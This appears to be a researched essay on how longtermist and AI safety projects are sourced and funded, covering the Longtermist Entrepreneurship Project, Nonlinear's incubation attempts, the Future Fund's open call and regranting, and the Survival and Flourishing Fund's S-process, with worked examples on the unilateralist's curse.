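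A quarter of the people contacted were at least willing to consider somebody else's idea, which weakens the objection to idea-first programmes that good founders want to pursue their own. But applying takes little effort, and none of the 12 had yet given up a job or spent a difficult year running the organisation. The pilot is therefore evidence that an incubator can recruit candidates for its ideas, but not that they will stay committed.

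The organisers said people were open to being nudged towards particular ideas "for better or worse". If talented people follow an incubator's suggestions, a bad one can waste years of their work.

After talking to experts, the organisers also gave up hope of finding a set of top-priority ideas that only needed founders. Most experts thought the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out. A proposal to train officials in AI policy, for example, might be excellent if a former senior official ran it but useless if a recent graduate did. This makes it hard to rank ideas before recruiting founders, for example with a weighted factor model, unless the ranking accounts for the kind of founder the programme can expect to recruit.

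### The case against a Y Combinator for longtermism

The organisers disagreed with the frequent suggestion that longtermists needed their own Y Combinator, the American accelerator that backs many young technology companies and expects a few to succeed enormously.

They estimated that there were only hundreds of potential longtermist entrepreneurs, compared with tens of thousands of ordinary ones. Y Combinator can choose among many teams that already have an idea, but very few people were starting longtermist projects on their own, so an accelerator that only picked the best existing teams would have few to choose from.

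To find ideas, longtermists usually have to rely more on research, strategy and forecasts of distant consequences, because they have no paying customers to react to a rough first version.

The organisers worried most about potential harm. They thought a failed longtermist project could do at least as much harm as a successful one does good. It could also "poison the well" by discouraging others from working in the same area. They thought most established funders were careful about this, and worried more about founders who funded themselves or relied on less experienced donors.

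They therefore wanted an incubator's staff to think through every idea themselves. Advice from specialists would help but wasn't enough, because a specialist might not know the person who would run the project, and only the staff would know both the person and the field. The matchmaking pilot supports part of this argument, since it showed that a respected patron's initial approval was worth little. It doesn't show that the staff would judge any better, and the fellowship suggests that they can be too generous to people they know.

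The demand for staff vetting also limits who can run an incubator. The organisers wanted a team that had founded organisations and advised new ones, knew longtermist fields well and had a good reputation among effective altruist funders. They would be sceptical of an AI safety incubator whose leaders had no experience in AI safety. Looking back, they weren't sure they had the right background themselves.

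They recommended several smaller programmes with narrower aims instead of another general incubator. One would be a "foundry", which would first develop ideas in a single field, possibly AI safety, and then launch organisations to pursue them. They expected this to be very difficult, and perhaps hard to fund, but very valuable if it worked. They also favoured more matchmaking and a community where entrepreneurs could meet. For medium-sized projects to support the effective altruism movement, they favoured an incubator, because they thought suitable founders were easier to find.

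### The dispute over caution

The main criticism came from An1lam, a forum user who had discussed the post-mortem with another user, AppliedDivinityStudies. An1lam feared that so much emphasis on experience and danger would put people off trying at all.

An1lam argued that a shortage of experienced founders was a reason to have an incubator. As far as An1lam knew, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had never founded an institute before Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the founders of GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism were also beginners. An1lam added that Y Combinator had started when there were fewer technology founders and had helped increase their number.

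Leung largely agreed. She said the organisers had meant only that few people were ready to found a substantial organisation straight away, and that a community or foundry could help others gain the experience. She objected to copying Y Combinator mostly because the kind of work was different, and less because of the number of founders.

An1lam's examples are all successes, and nobody has counted the beginners who failed. But the survey can't refute the argument either, because it recorded the experience people already had, not how quickly they could gain more. The fellowship was too small and too short to measure that. A better test would be to take a few dozen beginners through a longer programme and check several years later what they had built.

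Another commenter thought that beginners were a worse bet in AI and biosecurity than in software. When Dropbox started, nobody was an expert in storing files on the internet, so its founders could become the experts by building the product. A beginner who founds an AI safety organisation can't catch up with specialists just by starting work, and may do damage while trying. This is persuasive for a group that plans to do technical research, but less so for a training programme, whose founders can bring in experts to teach. MATS, for example, began as a student side project.

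An1lam accepted that longtermist projects could do harm but thought the concern was overblown. He or she argued that funders should ask whether a project, or their whole portfolio, was likely to do more good than harm on average, rather than reject every project that might go wrong.

Suppose, for example, that each of ten projects has a 20% chance of doing 50 units of good, a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise achieves nothing. Each has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, or 50 for all ten. A funder who refuses any risk of harm would reject them all and give up an expected 50 units. But if the chance of harm is 15%, each project has an expected value of −5 units, and funding all ten has an expected loss of 50. The break-even point is a 10% chance of harm. Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance of serious harm from a 15% chance for an organisation that doesn't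 exist yet, so two reasonable funders could use An1lam's rule and make opposite decisions.

The portfolio argument is also weaker if one project's failure damages others, as when a reckless campaign causes careful groups in the same portfolio to lose access to legislators.

Leung replied that she had some sympathy with the worry about too much caution, which was one of her reasons for starting the project. She would support a risky project if its founder had thought about the dangers, had reasonable ways to reduce them and still expected it to do much more good than harm. But she was more worried about founders taking too little care than too much.

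A third commenter, who had previously warned about accidental harm, mostly agreed with An1lam. Unless a project could do great harm from the start, this commenter cared more about being able to close it if it turned out to be harmful than about preventing all damage in advance. On this view, an incubator can make the field safer because the founders it funds and advises are more likely to listen when it tells them to stop. This also suggests that it may be a mistake to refuse to work with a risky founder who will go ahead anyway.

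The pilots showed that funders were cautious, but they can't settle whether that caution was justified. The fellowship's only funded project carried little risk and the matchmaking pilot launched nothing, so there were no harms or ambitious successes to compare.

An1lam suspected that the organisers preferred research and strategy because effective altruists already liked that work, and wanted the organisers to push people to build something, try it out and improve it. Leung answered that the fellowship's materials had drawn on ordinary start-up practice and that some of its advisers were experienced entrepreneurs, but she thought that projects had to rely more on planning where feedback was slow.

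Vollmer added that people who tried to think of start-ups for effective altruism rarely had ambitious, well-aimed ideas and often suggested another donation app. An1lam found this reasonable and told Leung that the two of them agreed much more than it had seemed, though perhaps not about downside risk. Nobody had yet tried the Y Combinator model on longtermist projects, so neither could point to results. Later start-up programmes for AI safety companies came closer to what An1lam had in mind.

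The organisers' advice to specialise found support more quickly. A later forum post, *Field-specific LE (Longterm Entrepreneurship)*, proposed copying Charity Entrepreneurship's method for AI safety alone, so that an incubator could choose more relevant ideas and judge founders' skills more easily. It also suggested asking Nonlinear for help, as its co-founder Kat Woods had also co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship. A commenter replied that they were already building something similar and were looking for a founder for their first project, an agency to find personal assistants and other staff for longtermists.

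## Nonlinear: asking AI safety groups for ideas, 2021 to 2023

In January 2022 Nonlinear advertised for someone to start an agency of this kind. It had announced a much larger plan on 18 March 2021, while the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project was still running. It planned to look for the most useful AI safety projects, partly by asking existing AI safety groups what they wanted done, and then make the best ones happen through grants, requests for proposals, advocacy or its own staff's work.

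Woods ran Nonlinear with Emerson Spartz, an investor and founder of the digital media company Dose, who worked at Nonlinear part-time. They said a single unnamed donor was paying for everything. They hoped to raise money later for particular ideas as they found them, and to attract donors who trusted their research enough to give without conditions.

### The canvass and the five steps

One reader suggested that established research organisations should pick the projects and leave Nonlinear to do the "grunt work". Woods replied that Nonlinear already planned, as one of its first steps, to ask existing AI safety organisations which ideas they wanted carried out and compile a comprehensive list. Nonlinear would still check each idea itself before launching it.

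A research group often knows of a useful task outside its own work but has nobody to spare for it, and may never mention it to another group with the same need. If six groups separately ask for the same thing, that is better evidence of demand than one person's good argument, but only someone who talks to all six will notice.

The weakness of a canvass is that the people who answer it have interests of their own. An organisation is unlikely to ask for a rival, or for a critic to check its results. Asking is also free. A group that would love a free recruiter might not pay a dollar for one. Nonlinear's own checks had to correct for this, and it planned to make them with a version of Charity Entrepreneurship's spreadsheet method:

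1. Collect as many ideas as possible in a spreadsheet.
2. Choose the best criteria for judging them, such as cost-effectiveness, and make each one a column.
3. Gather information on how well each idea does on each criterion.
4. Try to destroy the ideas by looking for contrary evidence or a consideration that rules them out.
5. Compare the survivors and work out how to get them done.

The fourth step is much harder in AI safety than in global health. A researcher who wants to destroy an idea for a vaccination charity can look for a trial in which a similar programme failed. Few such trials exist for AI safety projects, so the best contrary evidence is often an objection from someone who knows the field. The result depends on whom Nonlinear asks and how much weight it gives their answers.

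### The case for RFPs

Nonlinear expected to rely mainly on grants and RFPs, and it was most enthusiastic about RFPs. It asked readers to imagine a programme officer at a large foundation who has plenty of money and an idea for making AI safer. She finds that nobody is working on it, or that only one team is and she doubts its competence. She could leave to start the project herself, but she is more useful where she is. She could try to persuade an existing organisation to take it on, but that is socially awkward, and the right team may be hard to find. Ordinary grantmaking therefore limits her to projects that somebody else has already thought of.

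With an RFP she could announce that she would give up to $200,000 to the right team or teams. Nonlinear expected applications from organisations that hadn't known of her interest and from individuals who found the idea exciting. The announcement would also spread the idea by showing that there was money for it. RFPs would also let Nonlinear's researchers recommend whatever looked best, whether or not anyone was working on it.

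Nonlinear illustrated this with examples from charities in poor countries. A funder can make a broad request, such as reducing malaria infections in Uganda, or a narrow one, such as handing out 10,000 bed nets in one district. Applicants send a plan, a budget and reasons to trust them. The funder interviews the strongest candidates, picks one and then checks on progress, perhaps monthly or once a year. This takes much less management than doing the work in-house.

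The argument is sound but limited, and its examples make the approach look easier than it is. Many organisations know how to distribute bed nets, and a funder can count the nets. AI safety had far fewer organisations that could bid. In an undated page for donors, Nonlinear estimated that around one hundred people were working to make AI safe. A funder would also struggle to write a contract that specified a good result, because two experts might read the same report and disagree about whether it had reduced any risk.

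The $200,000 in the example would employ three people for about eleven months at $6,000 a month each. That is plenty for a defined piece of research, but a team that gave up secure jobs to found an organisation would soon have to look for more funding. Nonlinear also didn't yet have money for RFPs. It set no date for the first one and told interested readers to subscribe to its newsletter.

### Questions at the launch

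Readers of the announcement quickly pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and one asked how they would rank projects in a field they didn't know. Woods agreed that they lacked this background. She was learning machine learning, but mostly to talk more easily with specialists, and was very far from being able to contribute to the research.

One of Woods's two answers was that Nonlinear had a board of five advisers, including Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and Jonas Vollmer, one of the four grantmakers who had judged the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's fellows. Nonlinear was trying to add people from all the major safety organisations and was setting up a separate technical board of machine-learning experts. Several readers thought it also needed a full-time employee who knew the field. Woods said she was hiring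 permanent staff slowly because she wanted outside feedback and a firmer strategy first.

The other answer was that Nonlinear would focus on non-technical projects for now. This made the founders' background less of a problem, but left readers unsure what the organisation was for. One asked whether "non-technical" described Nonlinear's research methods or the projects it would support, and said they could think of few non-technical AI safety projects apart from policy work. Another had wondered if the scope included AI governance, better forecasting, tuition fees for doctoral students or even new companies trying to build safe AI. A third explained that many people already counted policy as part of AI safety. Woods gave one example, finding personal assistants for leading AI safety experts.

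This example is a service for people already in the field. That may be the most sensible place for an outsider to start, because a researcher can tell within weeks whether an assistant is useful and can easily replace a bad one. But it also suggests how much the founders' background could narrow the search. An incubator that can't judge technical work will tend to choose administrative projects, even if the most valuable idea on its list is a new research group.

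The most serious question came from a reader who worried that a project that looked naive, slapdash, inexpert or odd could damage the reputations and relationships of other people working on AI safety. Woods replied that she literally lost sleep over the danger of doing more harm than good. The previous year, she had asked experts about a project she was considering launching. Many liked the idea, but some were worried. Their reasoning didn't convince her, but she dropped the project because they had more experience, and she said Nonlinear would take a similar approach. She didn't identify the project or the objections, so outsiders can't tell whether dropping it prevented harm.

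### The unilateralist's curse

The reader who had asked about harm approved, and added the unilateralist's curse as another reason to defer to experts. The curse arises when several well-meaning people could each act alone in a way that might harm others. Each estimates whether acting would do good, and some estimates are too high by chance. Only one person has to act, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one is badly mistaken.

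Suppose ten groups consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one launches it is about 65%. With five groups it would be 41%, and with thirty, 96%.

The best argument for what Woods did is that the groups could do much better by comparing notes. Suppose each group approves a good project 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. An approval is then nine times as likely if the project is good, and a refusal is nine times as likely if it is harmful, so one refusal cancels one approval. A group that likes a project and learns that nine others turned it down should conclude that it has almost certainly made a mistake, even if it can't find the mistake.

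It doesn't follow that every expert should have a veto. That rule creates the opposite problem, because it takes only one over-pessimistic expert to stop a good project. With the same ten groups and the same error rates, the possible rules compare as follows:

| The project goes ahead if | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| At least one group approves | 65% | Almost nil |
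| At least three approve | 7% | Almost nil |
| At least six approve | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten approve | Almost nil | 65% |

A simple majority does far better in this example than either extreme. Real experts would do less well, because their errors aren't independent. People who read the same forum, trained under the same few researchers and depend on the same funders may all approve a bad idea for the same reason, in which case ten approvals are little more evidence than one. An incubator therefore has reason to consult people who generally disagree with each other, as Nonlinear said it hoped to do by recruiting advisers with all the major viewpoints.

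How much agreement to require should also depend on the stakes. If a project could do lasting harm, it may be worth losing some good projects to avoid that harm. An agency for assistants doesn't need that caution, and a founder who waited for ten experts to approve it would mostly waste their time. Woods accepted that no project would win universal approval, but she doesn't say in her story how many objections would have been enough, or from whom.

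### What became of the plan

No record has turned up of the canvass, of a list of ideas from it, or of the kind of RFP Nonlinear described, in which teams would bid for a contract. If Nonlinear did canvass the field, other people starting projects got little use from the answers.

Nonlinear's advertisement of January 2022 comes closest to an RFP. It was called a "Request for Founders" and was open for about two weeks. Nonlinear wanted someone to start an agency that would find personal assistants, and later other staff, for longtermist organisations. According to Nonlinear, hiring one employee often takes over 200 hours, and an agency could reduce the employer's part to an afternoon of final interviews.

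Nonlinear based part of its case for assistants on a calculation that it admitted was extremely oversimplified. If an assistant makes a researcher 10% more productive, giving one to each of the ten best researchers adds the equivalent of one more top researcher. On these figures, this makes sense only if a top researcher's time is worth more than ten times an assistant's, and Nonlinear clearly thought it was. It named Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Chris Olah, three of the best-known people in AI safety, as the sort of researcher the field could in effect duplicate.

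The more useful part of the vetting was checking who already did this work. Nonlinear found one organisation that hired assistants for longtermists, but only at a few academic institutes, and another that supplied only remote assistants. It asked the second about widening its work and learnt that this didn't fit the company's strategy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had stopped recruiting to concentrate on other work and was keen for someone else to take over. Nonlinear concluded that there was room for at least three full-time people. This kind of check takes little effort, but it shows only that a gap exists, not that clients would use the agency.

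Nonlinear offered seed funding of $30,000 to $150,000, meant to cover up to a year's salary, and one to six months of training from Woods and Spartz. Recent school leavers could apply, because Nonlinear cared most about "grit, altruism, and intelligence". The organisers of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had just spent a year worrying about the shortage of experienced founders. Nonlinear could worry less about experience because recruiting assistants requires no expertise in AI, and an inexperienced recruiter can do only limited damage.

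Nonlinear soon reported that it had found "three stellar people to incubate", and later added a note that the agency existed. Open Philanthropy gave $15,000 to support the incubation, half the smallest sum that Nonlinear had offered a founder. The number of assistants the agency placed is unknown. Much later, someone considering starting a similar service wrote that the attempt seemed to have left nothing that "stuck", and asked Woods what had gone wrong. No answer has been published, so the agency may have failed, merged into something else or ended when its founders moved on.

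Other projects went ahead without outside founders. The Nonlinear Library, which opened in October 2021, used text-to-speech software to turn posts from the EA Forum and similar sites into podcasts. EA Houses, which followed in April 2022, matched effective altruists who had a spare room with others who needed one. On its page for donors, Nonlinear listed the hiring agency and these two projects as ideas it had incubated, and said it aimed to launch dozens of charities. By then, its process was to research the best ideas, find founders, and connect them with mentors and funding. It had also dropped "Fund" from its name, and its focus moved back and forth between AI safety and existential risk in general.

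### Bounties and prizes

Nonlinear also tried paying other people for ideas. In November 2021, Spartz's *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty for coming up with a good bounty* offered $1,000 to anyone who suggested a task that a funder could reward with a bounty or describe in an RFP. He would show promising suggestions to people with relevant expertise and pay if a suggestion found a funder.

With an RFP, the funder picks a team and pays it to do the work, whereas with a bounty, anyone may do the work and the funder pays afterward for the best result. A bounty suits a funder who can't tell in advance who is capable, but the losing teams bear the cost of their own work. If five teams each put $10,000 worth of time into a task with a $20,000 bounty, the funder gets a result for $20,000, but the teams have spent $50,000 worth of time and four of them are paid nothing. One commenter preferred grants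 in most cases for this reason.

The suggestions included prizes for articles that corrected misconceptions about AI safety, more explanatory videos, and payments of $100 to $500 to people who published their old grant applications for others to learn from. The most ambitious was to offer leading mathematicians such as Terence Tao about $5 million each for a year's work on AI safety. A commenter asked somebody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, who replied that the field had no well-defined mathematical questions to give them, and that money alone probably wouldn't persuade a mathematician to change subject. Some supporters of the idea weren't convinced, since nobody had made the offer. But the exchange is a good example of how one conversation can help vet a project, by revealing a fundamental requirement that a spreadsheet of scores could easily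 miss.

Spartz thought there was an 80% chance that at least one suggestion would be funded by the end of February 2022, and he expected two to be. He didn't publish the result. A year later he reported that Nonlinear had built a platform for bounties, Superlinear, and had paid out "a few dozen" of them. The prizes covered much more than AI safety. One offered $5,000 to $10,000 to people who had increased their impact by declining credit for their work in ways that couldn't be made public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the winners deserved it.

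Commenters on Spartz's post asked for a public list of tasks worth doing, from which people could pick one and apply for money. The canvass could have produced something close to this. Another commenter was sceptical because many people had proposed or built such lists and none had caught on. This commenter thought that only a large organisation, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, had the staff to maintain a list and the standing to get people to use it. On that view, a small incubator could have completed the whole canvass and still had little effect on other people's choices.

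### One application for thirty funders

Nonlinear's later work on AI safety funding started instead with people who already had projects. It began after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with the Future Fund, a large longtermist grantmaker that had depended on FTX money. Nonlinear offered small grants to tide people over. The blogger Scott Alexander put it in touch with a few dozen other donors, and it showed about 30 of them every application whose author agreed to share it. Some donors investigated for themselves and shared what they found, while others, including Alexander, preferred to let Nonlinear decide.

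Nonlinear (2023) says the group gave out roughly $500,000 in this way. It estimates that sharing the applications may have led to four times as many people getting funded, with ten times as much money in total. These two guesses imply that Nonlinear alone would have given about $50,000, in grants less than half the size. That is plausible for a small organisation, but Nonlinear did not include a list of grants with the estimate, and some recipients might have found funding elsewhere.

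In April 2023 Nonlinear turned the idea into the Nonlinear Network. People with AI safety projects could fill in one form, or paste in an application they had already written, and Nonlinear would share it with more than 30 funders. In a later version of the announcement, Nonlinear put the number at about 50. Applicants could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million. Donors would see a database of applications that matched their interests and could contact applicants directly.

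Nonlinear had talked to dozens of people who earn to give (take well-paid jobs in order to donate), and many said they wanted to fund AI safety but couldn't find projects. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders and gave up if those refused. Nonlinear also argued that a single refusal means little, because large funders often have only one person read an application, and that person may be tired or know little about that part of the field. It added that even Y Combinator misses good companies, in a market where success eventually becomes obvious.

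This is a strong argument for having more than one judge, but it comes close to deliberately creating the unilateralist's curse. Thirty donors who decide separately will rarely all miss a good project, but they will also rarely all refuse a harmful one. With the 10% error rate from the earlier example, the chance that at least one of them would fund the harmful project is 96%. A commenter raised this worry, pointing out that the Long-Term Future Fund might detect a dangerous project and turn it down, while somebody else in the network might not. Nonlinear agreed that the issue was important but said it was less worried about it. This was a marked change of emphasis from 2020, when Woods had dropped a project because some experts objected.

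In the emergency grants, donors who had discussed applications with one another could learn why someone else had refused. This suggests that a network could keep most of the benefit by sharing reasons for refusal along with applications. A donor could then ignore "not my area" but take "this would reveal how to disable a safeguard" seriously.

Several readers also questioned whether Nonlinear should run the system at all. Anonymous accounts had been accusing it of mistreating people, and one reader liked the idea but didn't trust the organisation with it. Nonlinear replied that moderators had banned two users for creating about eight fake accounts, and that it was only introducing applicants to funders. The reader said these corrections reduced the criticism but didn't remove it. Another reader wanted an open-source tool that would give Nonlinear no way to influence who could apply to whom.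 This request is reasonable, because whoever runs such a database can affect the outcome without making any grants, for example by deciding which applications match a donor's interests.

There is no record of how much money the Network moved. In an undated talk for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, Woods presented the first round as a success and described plans for more, including quadratic funding. Under that system, a shared pot adds more money to projects with many small donors than to projects with one large donor. The summary of her talk gives no totals, and there is no known record of a second round.

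### Money, control and the 2023 dispute

Known grants to Nonlinear are modest, totaling about $865,000. EA Forum's wiki entry *Nonlinear* lists nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy gave another $15,000. The entry dates its totals to December 2023, but its edit history shows that they were already there in July 2022 and that an editor later changed only the date, so they may omit more recent grants. They also exclude private gifts, including a six-figure sum that Nonlinear says Spartz gave each year.

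On 7 September 2023 Ben Pace posted *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* on the forum, reporting former staff's allegations about how the founders had treated them. Nonlinear disputes the allegations, and on 12 December Woods published a long reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, describing the claims in its subtitle as false and misleading. A week later the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains criticised the investigation behind Pace's post in *Effective Aspersions*. The three posts drew more than 1,200 comments in total. The facts remain contested, but part of the argument was about the terms on which people work for an incubator and who controls the projects they build there, which every small incubator has to settle.

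Nonlinear's advertisements show how informal such work can be. In 2021 it offered its future executive assistant the chance to travel with Woods, who lived nomadically and planned to spend the winter in the Caribbean and the summer in Europe. An employee who travels and lives with an employer may depend on that person for work, housing and company, and can lose all three if they fall out. A tiny organisation also has no personnel department to complain to. Many people would still enjoy the arrangement, and the offer is not evidence that anybody was badly treated.

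Control of a new project can be just as unclear. Nonlinear told prospective founders of the hiring agency that they would be their own boss, but they would also be paid through Nonlinear and start with daily guidance from its founders, who would be available to join the board later. The advertisement left open who would employ the founder during that initial period, who would hold the money and who could close the project. The founder and the incubator could each sincerely believe the project was theirs. A page of written terms, agreed before the first payment, would settle most of these questions.

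Somebody also has to supervise the incubator. Nonlinear's advisers had agreed to vet its ideas, but advisers can normally only give an opinion, whereas a governing board can dismiss the chief executive. Rethink Charity was Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor for a time, and fiscal sponsorship gives an outside body some responsibility for money and staff. Donors who ask about an incubator's ideas could also ask to see an employment contract and the name of a board member who doesn't work there, both of which are quick to check.

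The last dated sign of activity from Nonlinear is a notice of 26 September 2024 announcing the closure of the Nonlinear Library after thousands of episodes (Nonlinear, 2024). The forums had started their own official audio channels, so new episodes would no longer have any counterfactual impact.

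## How grantmakers choose projects, 2022 to 2026

The Future Fund, whose collapse along with FTX led to Nonlinear's emergency grants, spent most of 2022 testing ways to find projects. When it launched in February, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The staff tried an open call for applications, a competition for project ideas and a network of regrantors, and also made grants to projects they had found themselves.

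Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) compared the results in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. By that June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, totaling $20 million.

### The open call

Staff published the areas they cared about, with examples of projects people could start, and advertised a short application form on Twitter. More than 1,700 people applied within the three-week window. A first reviewer scored each application out of 10. Staff and their advisers then discussed the plausible ones and funded 69, or 4%, for a total of $26 million or $27 million (the update gives both figures).

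About 20% of the applications scored 6 or more, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or roughly 61 grants. It accepted 9% of the 43% that scored 4 or more, or about 66 grants. The roughly 390 applications that scored at least 4 but less than 6 therefore produced only about five grants, or perhaps ten allowing for rounding. Staff said they spent much of their time on borderline cases and would try to spend less if they ran another call. On these figures, the fund could have rejected every application that scored below 6 and lost very little, unless the later reviewers were deferring to the first one's scores.

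The call mostly reached people the fund could have found anyway. Staff had hoped to attract founders from outside effective altruism, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Few applied, and most of the interesting applications came from people already in the movement or working on the fund's priorities. One reader objected that three weeks is too short for someone with a full-time job to work out a fundable plan. Another followed FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, on Twitter but first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. The shortage of applications from outside the movement is therefore only weak evidence that such founders don't exist.

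Staff thought their published list of examples had played a major part in shaping a few new projects, including Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of academic experts and received $250,000, and a forecasting project by the company Good Judgment. Staff had also asked for projects that could grow enormously. They wanted projects that would start small and grow after showing results, but some applicants requested tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once. Staff also complained that many applications were vague, and said they would rather see a first draft or a prototype than an abstract description.

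The ideas competition did worse. Beckstead and colleagues say only briefly that it and three public suggestion forms had produced less useful information than they hoped, and that they had discontinued the forms. They don't explain why, but the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had found most entries on lists of project ideas too thin the year before, and that may have been part of the problem here too.

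| Funding model | Grants | Total | Average | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | about $385,000 | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | about $185,000 | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Found by staff | 25 | $73 million | about $2.9 million | 1 grant, $5 million |

Staff thought their other activities could create more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. The grants that staff found themselves were a good use of time, but they expected that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones. They were most excited about regranting.

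### Regranting

The Future Fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a project, staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself.

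One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach's job offer from a law firm was about to expire. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it. Under an open call, he would have been considered only if he had applied during the right three weeks.

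Of the 168 grants, 110 were under $50,000, but the 11 large ones accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. Staff believed they wouldn't have known about most of the projects without the regrantors, but said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, on their own judgement. So the regrantors seem to have helped mainly by finding projects, and less by choosing projects the staff would have rejected.

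The fund reported that the regranting programme took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but it is unclear from the update whether this comparison included the regrantors' own time. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money.

Giving budgets to a hundred people could have produced the unilateralist's curse, which the staff check was meant to prevent. Staff reported that few recommendations looked harmful, and admitted that they might have blocked some good projects out of caution. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, a reply to critics, the fund conceded that it had explained its methods too little and said that, after feedback, it had begun to treat community-building grants as more sensitive.

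The fund planned to review the experiment after September and was preparing to recruit founders for projects it wanted to see, but FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that many promised grants would probably never be paid. Some grantees who had hired people or left jobs because of those promises were left without funding. FTX's bankruptcy estate also tried to recover grants that had already been paid, and Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million.

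Manifund's regranting programme gives regrantors personal budgets but lists the projects publicly, according to *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders. Anyone can therefore read a proposal before a regrantor funds it. The average grant is about $15,000, which suits a few months of one person's work better than launching an organisation.

In 2022, the Future Fund's readers argued about its practice of keeping regrantors' names private. One wanted a searchable list of regrantors with their email addresses. Others replied that applicants would tailor proposals to a regrantor's published opinions, and that every new acquaintance would seem to want money. A commenter knew a former grantmaker who had left the job partly because of the flattery. But outsiders couldn't approach regrantors whose names they didn't know, and after the open call ended, they had no other obvious way to seek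 the Fund's money.

The model spread further in 2026. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* describes a $1 million round run by a new site, grantmaking.ai, which offers grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and has three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers. The site's organisers want to build a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with endorsements and track records. The post also describes microgrants from Leo Gao, who sent Manifund a plan and launched the programme the same day. He asked for unusual ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and had made ten grants of $10,000 by that summer. A project that a committee would reject as odd has a better chance with someone like Gao, if he hears of it and has the expertise to judge it.

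### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to combine independent judges like these with a shared evaluation. According to the fund, its "S-process" (the S stands for simulation) consists of an algorithm and a series of meetings that Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed. The fund only recommends grants, and Tallinn pays for them.

An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first has to win a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from a volunteer with their own budget. The fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* put the number of volunteers at about 20, with about $10 million between them. Many of these grants are only $10,000 or $20,000, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

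The evaluators, called recommenders (there were twelve in 2025), then look through the eligible applications. Each recommender states how much each further dollar to a project would be worth (its marginal utility), rather than voting yes or no. The recommenders discuss their figures over several meetings and revise them. Tallinn similarly states how much he values giving each recommender more money to allocate. Software calculates the grants from these figures, and Tallinn can make final changes.

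In an invented example, a recommender called Ana considers two projects and values successive portions of $100,000 as follows.

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Project Y | 8 | 7 | 1 |

With $300,000 to allocate, the software funds the highest-scoring remaining portion each time. The first $100,000 goes to X, for 10 points, and the next two portions of $100,000 go to Y, for 8 and 7, giving a total of 25 points. Ranking the projects by their first portions and fully funding the top one first would have given X all the money, for 18 points. Another $100,000 would go to X, for 6 points.

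The Survival and Flourishing Fund can also advise other donors, but only because its recommenders give more than a yes or no. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the fund's recommendations for money beyond what Tallinn was giving.

The choice of recommender matters as much as the arithmetic. Suppose a second recommender, Ben, scores the first two portions of X at 4 and 2, and those of Y at 3 and 2. He gives 7 to the first portion of a third project, Z, which Ana thinks is worthless. The funder now has $400,000. If it averages their scores, the four best portions are X's first (7), Y's first (5.5), Y's second (4.5) and X's second (4). Z's first portion averages only 3.5, so Z gets nothing. If the funder instead lets Ana allocate $300,000 and Ben $100,000, Ben gives his share to Z.

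The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the fund's system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that its list of recommendations doesn't represent the group's average opinion. In the 2025 list, roughly a third of the projects received money from only one of the round's three panels and nothing from the average of all the recommenders. These included two incubators, Catalyze Impact, which got $74,000 from one panel, and Seldon Lab, which got $53,000 from another.

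This helps unusual projects, but the danger is the same as with thirty donors who decide separately. Another recommender's objection doesn't stop a grant, but the fund publishes an asterisk for each recommender who wants to disown it. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute received a recommendation of $119,000, all from one panel, with two asterisks. The next donor can at least see that recommenders objected, but can't learn why from the asterisks alone.

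The software's rule can also fail for new organisations. It works well if each further portion of funding is worth less than the one before, but a start-up may be useless below a certain size. If the first $100,000 pays for half a team that achieves nothing and the second completes the team, the true values might be 0 and 20. If the software considered only the next portion, it would never fund the second $100,000. A recommender can avoid this by entering 10 and 10, but only if they notice the problem.

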